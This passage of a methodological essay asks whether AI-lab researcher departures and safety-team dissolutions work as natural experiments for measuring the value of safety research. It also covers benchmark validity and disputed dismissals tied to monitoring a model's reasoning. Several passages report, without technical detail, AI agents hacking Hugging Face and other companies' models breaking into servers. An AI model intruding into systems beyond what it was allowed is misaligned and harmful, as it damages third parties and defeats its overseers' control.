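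Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that people tend to treat research as relevant to safety by default if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even when it resembles ordinary work on making models more capable. They also point out that researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety research when they apply for safety grants. A funder's withdrawal could therefore change how researchers describe their work faster than it changes the work itself.

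Hiding the authors' names and employers from the classifier removes part of the problem, and Silva and Oduro gave their models only titles and abstracts. But authors may stop mentioning alignment in their abstracts once their employer has lost interest in it. This would most affect the label with the weakest agreement, since it depends on how central the authors make safety sound. A better check would be to have people read the methods of a sample of papers without knowing the dates or authors. The sample should include papers from before and after the event in both groups, because s and f have to be equal across all four sets.

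### Whether other researchers use the work

Citations are the usual measure of uptake. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety research may be unusually useful, or it may just attract attention or come largely from prominent institutions. Researchers also cite papers out of courtesy or to criticize them. And a citation doesn't show that the later work depended on the earlier paper, since others may have been about to publish the same idea.

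Averages are also unstable, because a few papers collect most of the citations. ETO defines an article as highly cited if it is in the top 10% of the field for its year. In its newer data, about 14% of articles with American authors are highly cited, and they account for about two-thirds of all citations to such articles. One highly cited paper could therefore greatly change a small team's average. Counting how many of the team's papers reach the top 10% for their year is safer, and it avoids comparing old papers with new ones that have had less time to be cited.

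Abstracts can show whether researchers changed subject. A language model can turn each abstract into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects get similar lists. The investigator then measures how far a researcher's later papers are from the earlier ones, and subtracts the distance measured in the same way for comparison researchers. The subtraction is necessary because the whole field's vocabulary keeps changing.

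Sorting papers into topics is simpler, but shares can mislead here too. Silva and Oduro report that agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 and "almost disappeared". But their totals imply about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the topic stayed about the same size while the rest of safety research grew. Classifiers can also produce similar totals but different topic breakdowns. The three-conference count and Silva and Oduro both put safety at a little over 6% of papers in 2025. But the three-conference count has adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, as the largest topic in 2020–2022, while Silva and Oduro put interpretability and related work at more than half of safety papers in 2020. The different conferences and the small numbers of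 papers may each explain some of this.

Time until a result appears is a natural measure for testing whether a group made discoveries happen sooner. The investigator would list the results in advance, then record when each one appeared in the affected and comparison topics. Results that have not appeared by the end of the study should stay in the data, since dropping them would remove the longest delays. When two groups make the same discovery independently, as seems to have happened with sparse autoencoders, the time between the two discoveries gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the first group made the result available. Publication dates are only a proxy for discovery dates, especially if a company holds papers back.

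A check by someone outside the group is a stronger sign that a result has been taken up. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for such checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on learning from human feedback, three on safety testing, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

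This evidence is weak because Navaie coded the papers alone and there were only ten, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to 27.8%. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way. The measure is also strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication done after its release. Counting later replications would be fairer. But if independent checks are this rare, they can't serve as the main outcome of a natural experiment, because a rate near zero can't fall much when a team disappears.

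### Whether companies use it

Adoption in released models is a more relevant outcome. An investigator can record whether the developer's documents for each release mention a method, then compare the dates of first use or the share of releases that use it. Research papers provide little information about adoption. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% used evidence from audits.

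The record therefore depends on what companies disclose, and a company can stop mentioning a method it still uses. Companies also adopt methods for commercial reasons as well as for safety. A method that makes a chatbot more helpful will spread quickly whether or not it reduces risk, while one that makes dangerous behaviour less likely may hardly spread if it makes the product somewhat worse.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests they ran on it. An investigator could record how many dangers the developer tested for, how many outside organisations took part and how long those organisations had. If a company dissolved a safety team and its next system cards covered fewer dangers, while its competitors' cards did not, that would be some evidence that the team had influenced testing. But a longer card may only reflect a new law or more public attention, and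 automated tests can continue for years after the people who designed them have left.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Serious failures are too rare and too poorly recorded for most studies to use, so investigators would have to rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Ren and colleagues argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is.

"Safetywashing" uses the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It combines each model's results into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks so that the scores vary as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The paper then calculates the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the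 same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting three kinds of attack that try to get harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
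| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks look much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability and the computing power used in training.

A model's size can affect its scores on alignment tests, which can bias a natural experiment in either direction. If a company dissolved its safety team and then trained a bigger model, it could report better scores for truthfulness, and an investigator could miss harm caused by the dissolution. The bigger model might also do worse on a test of sycophancy, and an investigator could blame the dissolution for a decline that would have happened anyway. Comparing models of similar capability from different companies would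 help with both errors.

A high correlation doesn't prove that safety research contributed nothing, since the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe. But base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots, also showed correlations of 0.70 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on MT-Bench, which is evidence against this explanation for those two benchmarks.

Later research supports part of the critique and complicates the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and also found that scores on some safety tests track capability. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text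 gives no answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just be bad at reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models in quite different orders. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did. They don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have several separate parts. But an investigator who can choose among such tests after seeing the scores can probably find one that shows an effect.

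How a single test is scored also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this program would score 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 real models. Capability, measured by a general knowledge test, correlated at 0.71 with a score that weights safe and unsafe records equally, but at only 0.16 with the ability to recognise safe ones.

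Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among their first seven models but 0.02 among 18 models. A study of one company's releases could easily have seven models or fewer.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on the failures of AI agents, gives the most hopeful answer. It concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety has reduced vulnerability by substantially more than gains in general capability would predict. If so, a safety team's work could show up in a model's scores. The best tests for detecting it are probably those on which scores do not improve with capability, such as tests of resistance to attacks, with the test and scoring rule chosen beforehand.

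### When people disagree about what was good for safety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, is the hardest case to classify. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers from the companies, and 31 were about improving human feedback, so excluding this work would leave 49. They accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research.

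Supporters say that an AI system has to understand what people want before it can be safe, and that directing a system is a different problem from making it more powerful. Ren and colleagues reply that people prefer competent answers, so training on their preferences makes models more capable, and standard tests can hardly distinguish better alignment from greater capability. They doubt that these tests would reveal whether a capable system could misread its instructions disastrously, though they don't deny that it could.

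No natural experiment can settle that argument, but a study can keep it separate from the question of what the event changed. The investigator estimates the effect on each kind of work and lets readers attach their own values:

overall effect = (value of RLHF × change in RLHF papers) + (value of other work × change in other papers)

Suppose a team's dissolution leads to four fewer papers a year on RLHF and three fewer on other safety topics, and that everyone values the other papers at 1 each. Someone who also values the RLHF papers at 1 each sees a loss of 7. Someone who thinks they make no difference to safety values them at 0 and sees a loss of 3. A critic who thinks they do harm and values them at −1 each sees a gain of 1. Everyone who values an RLHF paper above −0.75 can agree that the dissolution did harm, even if they disagree about RLHF.

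## Do researchers' departures from AI companies work as natural experiments?

Most departures from AI companies don't work well as natural experiments. Researchers usually choose when to leave, often because of the company's direction, and then keep working elsewhere. A scientist's sudden death is a better natural experiment, since the scientist doesn't choose the timing and does no further work.

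Researchers choose when to leave, and their timing can undermine the parallel-trends assumption, for example if they leave because the company is cutting staff and computing power for safety work.

A researcher who moves to another employer still works in the field, so the move can show whether it matters where they work but not, as a death can, what the field would be like without them. If a study finds that a move had no effect, the researcher may still be irreplaceable and just as useful to the new employer as to the old one.

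### Why people left

The group that left OpenAI in 2020–21 to found Anthropic was probably the biggest loss of safety researchers by any AI company. It included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah and, as *Pathways to AGI* notes, the engineer Ben Mann. It is also one of the hardest departures to use as a natural experiment. The founders already disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and because they left together, nobody can separate the effect of losing one from the effect of losing the others. Anthropic didn't exist before they left, so it has no earlier period for comparison. It also became OpenAI's competitor, which could have changed OpenAI's research for commercial reasons. An investigator might learn more from the founders' university coauthors, who didn't change employers.

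Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 looks simpler because it involved one person, with a known date and destination. But Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". He also complained that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total. If the shortage had already slowed his colleagues, their output would probably have kept falling even if he had stayed.

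Leike was one of eight safety-minded employees who left OpenAI within a few months, by Transformer's count. The eight included his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, and two people whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company had also begun folding Leike's team into other research groups weeks earlier. An investigator using yearly counts of papers could at best estimate the combined effect of everything that happened at OpenAI that spring.

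Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore) reports that he had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025, and had worked on sycophancy and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. An investigator could at least follow a defined team working on known subjects, but the team had existed for only about a year, which is too short to establish a trend. OpenAI would also be a doubtful comparison, because safety researchers publicly left both companies within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*).

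Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention but is even less useful for measuring the influence of alignment research, because he didn't do any. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* quotes him as saying he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

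The timing of his departure suggests a better design. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity vested, which is when he could have kept his shares in the company. Many people presumably wait for that date before leaving. The company sets it long in advance, so it may determine when they leave while being unrelated to how the research is going that month. An investigator with employment records could compare teams whose leading members happened to have early vesting dates with teams whose leading members had late ones. However, colleagues may also know the dates and prepare for the departures.

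### The dismissals of October 2026

A researcher who is fired doesn't choose the departure date. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. OpenAI's security team had asked the three to unlock their personal phones about a week earlier, but a week's warning is negligible in a study that counts papers by the year.

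Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July. Balesni had helped investigate the hack and was working with other companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

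OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement printed in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company denied that the firings were about raising safety concerns but gave no details of the violations. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The investigation followed a news story that claimed a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's latest model, more powerful but its thinking less visible. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to reporters.

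The researchers dispute this account. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they deny being the source of the story and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

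In both accounts, the dismissals grew out of a dispute over the work that an investigator would want to measure. If the researchers are right, OpenAI removed people who opposed designs that would be harder to monitor. Adopting those designs might shrink OpenAI's research on reading models' reasoning even if all three researchers had stayed. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals came from an inquiry into a leak about the same designs, and the inquiry focused on people who worked closely with outsiders. The suddenness of the dismissals rules out most anticipation, but it doesn't make the trends parallel.

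The dismissals may also have frightened the people who remained. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns, while OpenAI says that it encourages debate. If OpenAI's monitoring research declines, the cause could be the loss of three good researchers or fear among everyone else. One way to separate these effects would be to study employees who dealt with outside safety organisations but had never worked with the three, because they would have had reason to be afraid but would not have lost a collaborator.

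Other difficulties are more ordinary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days after the dismissals that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned. OpenAI says it is about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors, which could increase the work the three cared about. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI only after leading a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, so their record there is short. The paper's co-authors included people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the companies an investigator would naturally use for comparison.

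### When the comparison company gains

Suppose companies A and B each publish 10 safety papers a year, and a researcher who writes 4 of A's papers moves to B. Nobody else changes what they do.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Company B | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Difference-in-differences (A minus B) | | | −8 |
| Total for the field | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An investigator who compares A with B will report that the departure reduced A's output by 8 papers a year. The true loss is 4, because the other 4 are B's gain from the researcher's arrival. The field's total output does not change.

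The solution is to compare each company with a third one that the move didn't affect. If company C stays at 10 papers, comparing A with C gives −4 and comparing B with C gives +4, which add up to the correct total. But few companies train the most advanced models, and researchers move among them, so an unaffected company may be hard to find. A public resignation can also affect every company at once. In his resignation post, Coxon addressed researchers at other labs, and Fortune (2026) reports that he called on them to follow his lead.

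The researcher in this example also has no influence on other people's output. Excluding the researcher's own papers, A publishes 6 papers both before and after the move, and B publishes 10. To find influence, an investigator has to check whether A's remaining staff publish fewer than 6 papers after the move, or whether B's existing staff publish more than 10.

### Following the collaborators

Azoulay and colleagues studied the coauthors of medical researchers who had died. Their method could be used to measure the influence of a researcher who leaves an AI company, with some changes because that researcher is still working.

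The investigator first lists the people who were the researcher's collaborators as of a date before anyone knew of the move. The list might include everyone who had coauthored a paper with the researcher in the previous five years. Since Oettl found larger losses after the deaths of helpful scientists, it could also include people who had thanked the researcher in their papers. The investigator adds nobody to the list later, because people who start working with the researcher after the move do so partly as a result of it.

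Each collaborator then needs a match at the same career stage, with a similar publication record and subject, who worked with a comparable researcher who did not move. The match should have no close ties to the researcher who moved or to either company.

Next, the investigator sorts the collaborators by whether they worked at the old company, the new one or neither on the original date. They stay in that group even if they change jobs. Otherwise, if the three most productive colleagues followed the researcher to the new company, the old group would seem less productive and the new group more productive, though nobody's work had changed. A collaborator at neither company, such as a university coauthor, can go on working with the researcher, so a fall in that person's output might mean that the new employer restricts outside collaboration.

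The investigator compares each group with its matches year by year, and then adds up the results. Here is an invented example:

| Group | People | Change in papers per person per year | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators at the old company | 20 | −0.3 | −6.0 |
| Collaborators at the new company | 10 | +0.4 | +4.0 |
| Collaborators at neither | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The researcher who moved | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
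| Total | 61 | | −1.5 |

A study of the old company alone would report a loss of 6 papers a year, four times the net loss. The investigator has to divide the credit for joint papers among their authors, or one paper could count several times. The total leaves out people who had never worked with the researcher, such as a replacement at the old company, or outsiders who move into the subject, as happened after the deaths of star medical researchers. A separate count of all papers on the subject would help to include their papers.

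The total effect of a departure should include any change in the researcher's own output, since moving can change it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe a study which found that star security analysts performed worse after changing firms, but that the drop was smaller if they brought teammates or joined a more capable firm. If the same is true of AI researchers, the output of Anthropic's founders may have suffered less because they left together than it would have if they had left separately.

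### What the new employer gains

In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) measured what happens to a department after a star scientist joins it. They followed 140 departments of evolutionary biology in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. They defined a star as a scientist whose earlier papers put them in the top 10% of the field for citations, and 106 departments hired at least one during the study. They used difference-in-differences to compare the changes in departments after their first star arrived with the changes in departments that had not yet hired a star and in the 34 that never did.

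Output per scientist, weighted by citations and excluding the star's own contribution, rose by about 46%. But the output of scientists who were already there showed no clear change on average. The increase seems to have come mainly from people recruited after the star arrived, whose earlier work was cited about 64% more than that of previous recruits.

The effect on existing staff differed by subject. The 9% who had cited the star's work before the star arrived increased their output by 96%, apparently in large part by writing papers with the star. The output of the other 91% seems to have fallen slightly, perhaps because money and jobs went to the star's subject, but that estimate could be due to chance.

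The gains came at lower-ranked departments. In the 25 most productive departments, the estimates imply that total output barely changed and existing staff's output fell by about 46%. A leading AI company that hires a famous safety researcher may be more like those top departments, in which case the 46% average gain would be a poor estimate of the hire's effect.

Agrawal and colleagues are careful about calling their results causal, because stars may choose departments that are already improving, or a department may spend a large donation on a star and other things at the same time. They found no sign of improvement before the stars arrived. They also found no clear rise in output among developmental biologists at the same universities, who would probably have shared in any general increase in money. These checks make both explanations less likely but can't rule out a donation meant only for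 evolutionary biology.

If better recruits explain most of the gain, the field as a whole may gain little, since those recruits would otherwise have worked somewhere else. Agrawal and colleagues lean towards this interpretation. They also found that the departure of a star reduced a department's output and the quality of its later recruits. In a 2016 study that they cite, Waldinger found that departments in Nazi Germany that lost eminent scientists then struggled to recruit other successful ones, although he had earlier found no harm to the colleagues who stayed. An investigator studying Leike's departure should therefore also look at whom OpenAI and Anthropic were able to hire in the following years, because a study of his old colleagues alone would miss any effect on recruitment.

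### Deleting people from a network

A different approach is to delete researchers from a co-authorship network and measure what changes. Roytburg and Miller built a network of 4,564 researchers who had published on AI safety or AI ethics, linking any two who had written a paper together. In the full network, 83.1% of links were between members of the same community. When they deleted the 400 best-connected researchers, the figure rose to 90.7%, which could suggest that a few people hold the two communities together.

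Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of coauthors that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of these chains, but their share fell to zero after the 100 best-connected authors were deleted. However, the top 1% is only about 46 people, so the deletions would be expected to remove most of them. The share also fell to zero in two kinds of randomised network. One kept the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels, while the other kept each author's number of links but changed which authors they were linked to.

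The results for the top 5% of authors are more informative because their share doesn't disappear:

| Authors deleted | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Randomised links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share fell by 37 percentage points in the actual network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with randomised links. These figures don't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that the collapse far outpaces the one in the randomised networks. Deleting the best-connected people from a network like this would produce most of the apparent fragility.

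Even a much sharper result would not be a causal estimate. Deleting an author erases all their past links but leaves everyone else unchanged. In reality, some of the coauthors would have met through someone else, and another researcher might have taken over the connecting role. The deleted author may also have many links because the subject was popular, rather than because they brought people together. Deletion also doesn't represent a departure from a company, since researchers who change jobs can keep writing with their old coauthors. A real test would take well-connected authors who stopped publishing for unrelated reasons and check whether their coauthors then worked less across the divide than the coauthors of similar authors who kept publishing.

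### Influence on public attention

Coxon's resignation probably had little direct effect on alignment research, but it may have changed the public debate a great deal. Fortune (2026) reports that his post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams, while Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes Coxon as one of hundreds of similar people at AI companies. Attention to a resignation is therefore a poor measure of what the person contributed to research.

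The effect on attention is also hard to isolate. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the public had become more receptive during the year, partly because of the Hugging Face hack and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI. The hack also helped cause the resignation, since Coxon has said METR's report on it shook him. So the hack made people more worried about AI both directly and by helping to prompt Coxon's post.

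Coxon posted on 9 September, and attention surged, then grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI announced more access for outside evaluators on 12 September. Daily data on news coverage and web searches in the three days between would be the clearest evidence of the post's own effect. After that, the investigator has to decide whether the executives were responding to Coxon, in which case their statements are part of his effect, or would have spoken anyway. Someone else's resignation might also have set off the same reaction a few weeks later.

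Researchers can also influence a company without leaving it. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and that the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology. If the employees are right, part of their power comes from being scarce and able to quit. Comparing the company before and after one of them leaves could miss that power entirely, because the remaining employees can still threaten to quit.

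## Does the dissolution of a safety team work as a natural experiment?

Breaking up a whole safety team has some advantages over a single resignation as a natural experiment, because it affects many people on the same date and most of them didn't choose it. But AI companies that do this usually keep most of the team's members and give them other jobs. The event is then better evidence of what the members added by working as a team than of how much they contribute overall. Most of these reorganisations also happened during other upheavals, so it is hard to tell which change caused what.

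### What happened to each team

| Team | Date | What happened to the staff | What else changed | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders left; other research groups absorbed the work | Other safety staff left; the team had complained about a shortage of computing power | No |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its head left; the others joined other teams | The chief technology officer left in September and the head of safety systems in November | No |
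| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams, and the leader became "chief futurist" | OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness | Only the team's purpose |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | End of July 2026, reportedly | Senior staff took over separate risks; the leader moved to a narrower topic | The Hugging Face hack, the exit of the head of safety, a merger of safety with research, plans for a stock-market listing | Yes, OpenAI denies disbanding it |
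| Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | Planned for early September 2026 | About 90 people moved together to another division | New leadership at DeepMind | Only the effect on the work |
| Oxford, Future of Humanity Institute | April 2024 | The university let the remaining contracts end | A freeze on hiring and fundraising since 2020 | Not the closure itself |

These teams did different work. Superalignment worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, while a separate team, Safety Systems, worked on preventing misuse of existing models, as Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* explains. AGI Readiness, under Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the work people do. Preparedness tested whether new models could cause catastrophes, for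 example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

It is less clear what Mission Alignment did. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group that promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. TechCrunch, quoted on the website Ftrain, describes the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and employees. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) credits the team with making AI systems follow human intentions, and Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, also connects it with the company's models. If it was a communications team, its dissolution can't show anything about alignment research. An investigator should check what the seven members worked on before counting the team as a case.

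OpenAI disputes that its Preparedness team was dissolved at all. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI shut the team down at the end of July. OpenAI told both TNW and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. TNW notes that the Financial Times described much the same arrangement. An investigator could therefore define the event as the division of the work by subject, which both accounts support, without settling whether the team was "disbanded". If a central team still exists, though, the change was smaller than the Financial Times report suggests, and a finding of no effect would be weak evidence about what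 happens when a company does close such a team.

Google decided to move a 90-person safety team out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people. Some members feared losing access to the people who develop Google's Gemini models and asked to join research teams that were staying, but Google refused. The refusal is useful to an investigator because it kept the most worried researchers from sorting themselves into the unaffected group. Since the team stays together, the move could show how much a safety team gains from working close to a model's developers. In the OpenAI cases, by contrast, people stayed in the company's technical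 organisation but lost their team.

### What a dissolution could show

An investigator might want to know whether belonging to the team helped its members do safety research. This requires a record of what each member worked on, and with whom, before and after the dissolution. Published papers provide part of this record, and the company's data on projects and computing use would provide much more. The natural comparison group is safety researchers at the same company whose teams were not dissolved.

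Dissolving a safety team may not reduce the company's overall safety research, because former members might continue their work in new teams or other people might take over what they dropped. To find out, an investigator would need to measure the papers, staff and computing power devoted to safety across the whole company, and get the same figures for other companies.

To find how the dissolution affected the safety of the company's models, the investigator would need to know which dangers the company tested for in each release, how the model did, whether the company delayed anything because of the results, and what went wrong after release. The investigator would also need the same data for rival models of similar capability.

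The answers could easily conflict. TNW makes a reasonable case for splitting up a central risk team, because such a team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while people who sit next to the engineers can get problems fixed. If that is right, the members of a dissolved team might publish less while the models become safer. TNW also gives the opposing argument, that nobody now has a complete view and that the people who make the decisions work in the teams shipping the product. Counting the members' papers can't show which argument is right.

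### Superalignment

Suppose the remaining Superalignment researchers wrote a third fewer alignment papers in the two years after May 2024 than similar researchers elsewhere. The reason could be the end of the team or the loss of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. An investigator could partly check this by comparing members who had written papers with either leader to those who hadn't, since all of them lost the team but only the first group lost a coauthor. The check is only partial because leaders also choose projects and argue for resources, so their departure would have affected members who had never written with them.

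The shortage of computing power that Leike complained about is harder to deal with, because the team's output may already have been falling before it was dissolved. An investigator would want to use the period before the shortage as the baseline, but OpenAI only announced the team in July 2023. That leaves at most ten months of normal work, less than many research projects take. Internal records of computing use would help by showing when the shortage began and which projects it affected.

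Because OpenAI reassigned the staff, the investigator would have to follow everyone who was on the Superalignment team at, say, the end of 2023. Members of Safety Systems could serve as a comparison group because they shared an employer, a chief executive and the same public controversies. But if some Superalignment researchers joined Safety Systems and helped their new colleagues, the comparison would exaggerate the loss.

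Even if all of this worked, the result would mostly measure the value of having a separate team. Finding no change in the members' work after the team dissolved wouldn't mean that OpenAI could have done without those people.

### Preparedness and the month of July 2026

The Preparedness case has the same problems and several more. On 10 July, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under one vice president. This was the second such merger in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). That month, OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and described the changes to Preparedness as streamlining.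 TNW reports that Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would remove the changes that affected every company equally. What remains is

change at OpenAI relative to rivals = effect of splitting the team + effect of the head's exit + effect of the hack + effect of the planned listing

This is one equation with four unknowns, even if the effects simply add up, which they may not. Suppose OpenAI's output fell by 10 safety papers a year relative to its rivals. Each row of this invented table explains the fall equally well:

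| | Splitting the team | Head's exit | Hack | Planned listing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The split did all the damage | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| The split did nothing | 0 | −4 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| The hack hid most of the damage | −18 | −2 | +12 | −2 | −10 |

More data on OpenAI would make the estimate of the total more precise, but it wouldn't help the investigator tell which row is right. Precise dates could help if each change had an immediate effect and the changes were far enough apart. But research takes months to turn into papers, and the changes all fell within a few weeks, except for the listing, which has no single date.

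A rival that suffered a similar hack but kept its safety team would be a more useful comparison, because its response would give an estimate of the third term. Anthropic and Meta are possible candidates, since Blueprint for Free Speech reports that their models also broke into other companies' servers that summer. But the incidents differed in scale, and OpenAI's hack probably made its rivals more careful too.

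Choosing the wrong outcome to measure could reverse the conclusion. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, and in September it gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. A simple before-and-after comparison would show that OpenAI became more cautious after it split up its safety team. A likelier explanation for the caution is that Astra was more dangerous than earlier models and that the hack had frightened people.

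Other personnel changes before and after the event also make its effect harder to isolate. Aleksander Madry, who first led Preparedness, moved to other work in mid-2024. The last leader, Dylan Scandinaro, held the job for only about five months before he moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and in the same month Madry announced that he was coming back to work on safety risks with the chief scientist, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Researchers therefore have only about two months, August and September, to observe the effect of the split before the next big changes.

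Google also made other changes around the time of its safety team's planned move. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that DeepMind's leadership changed in early August, about a month before the planned move. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation. If safety research at DeepMind declined afterwards, the new leadership could be the reason.

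### A closure decided by a university

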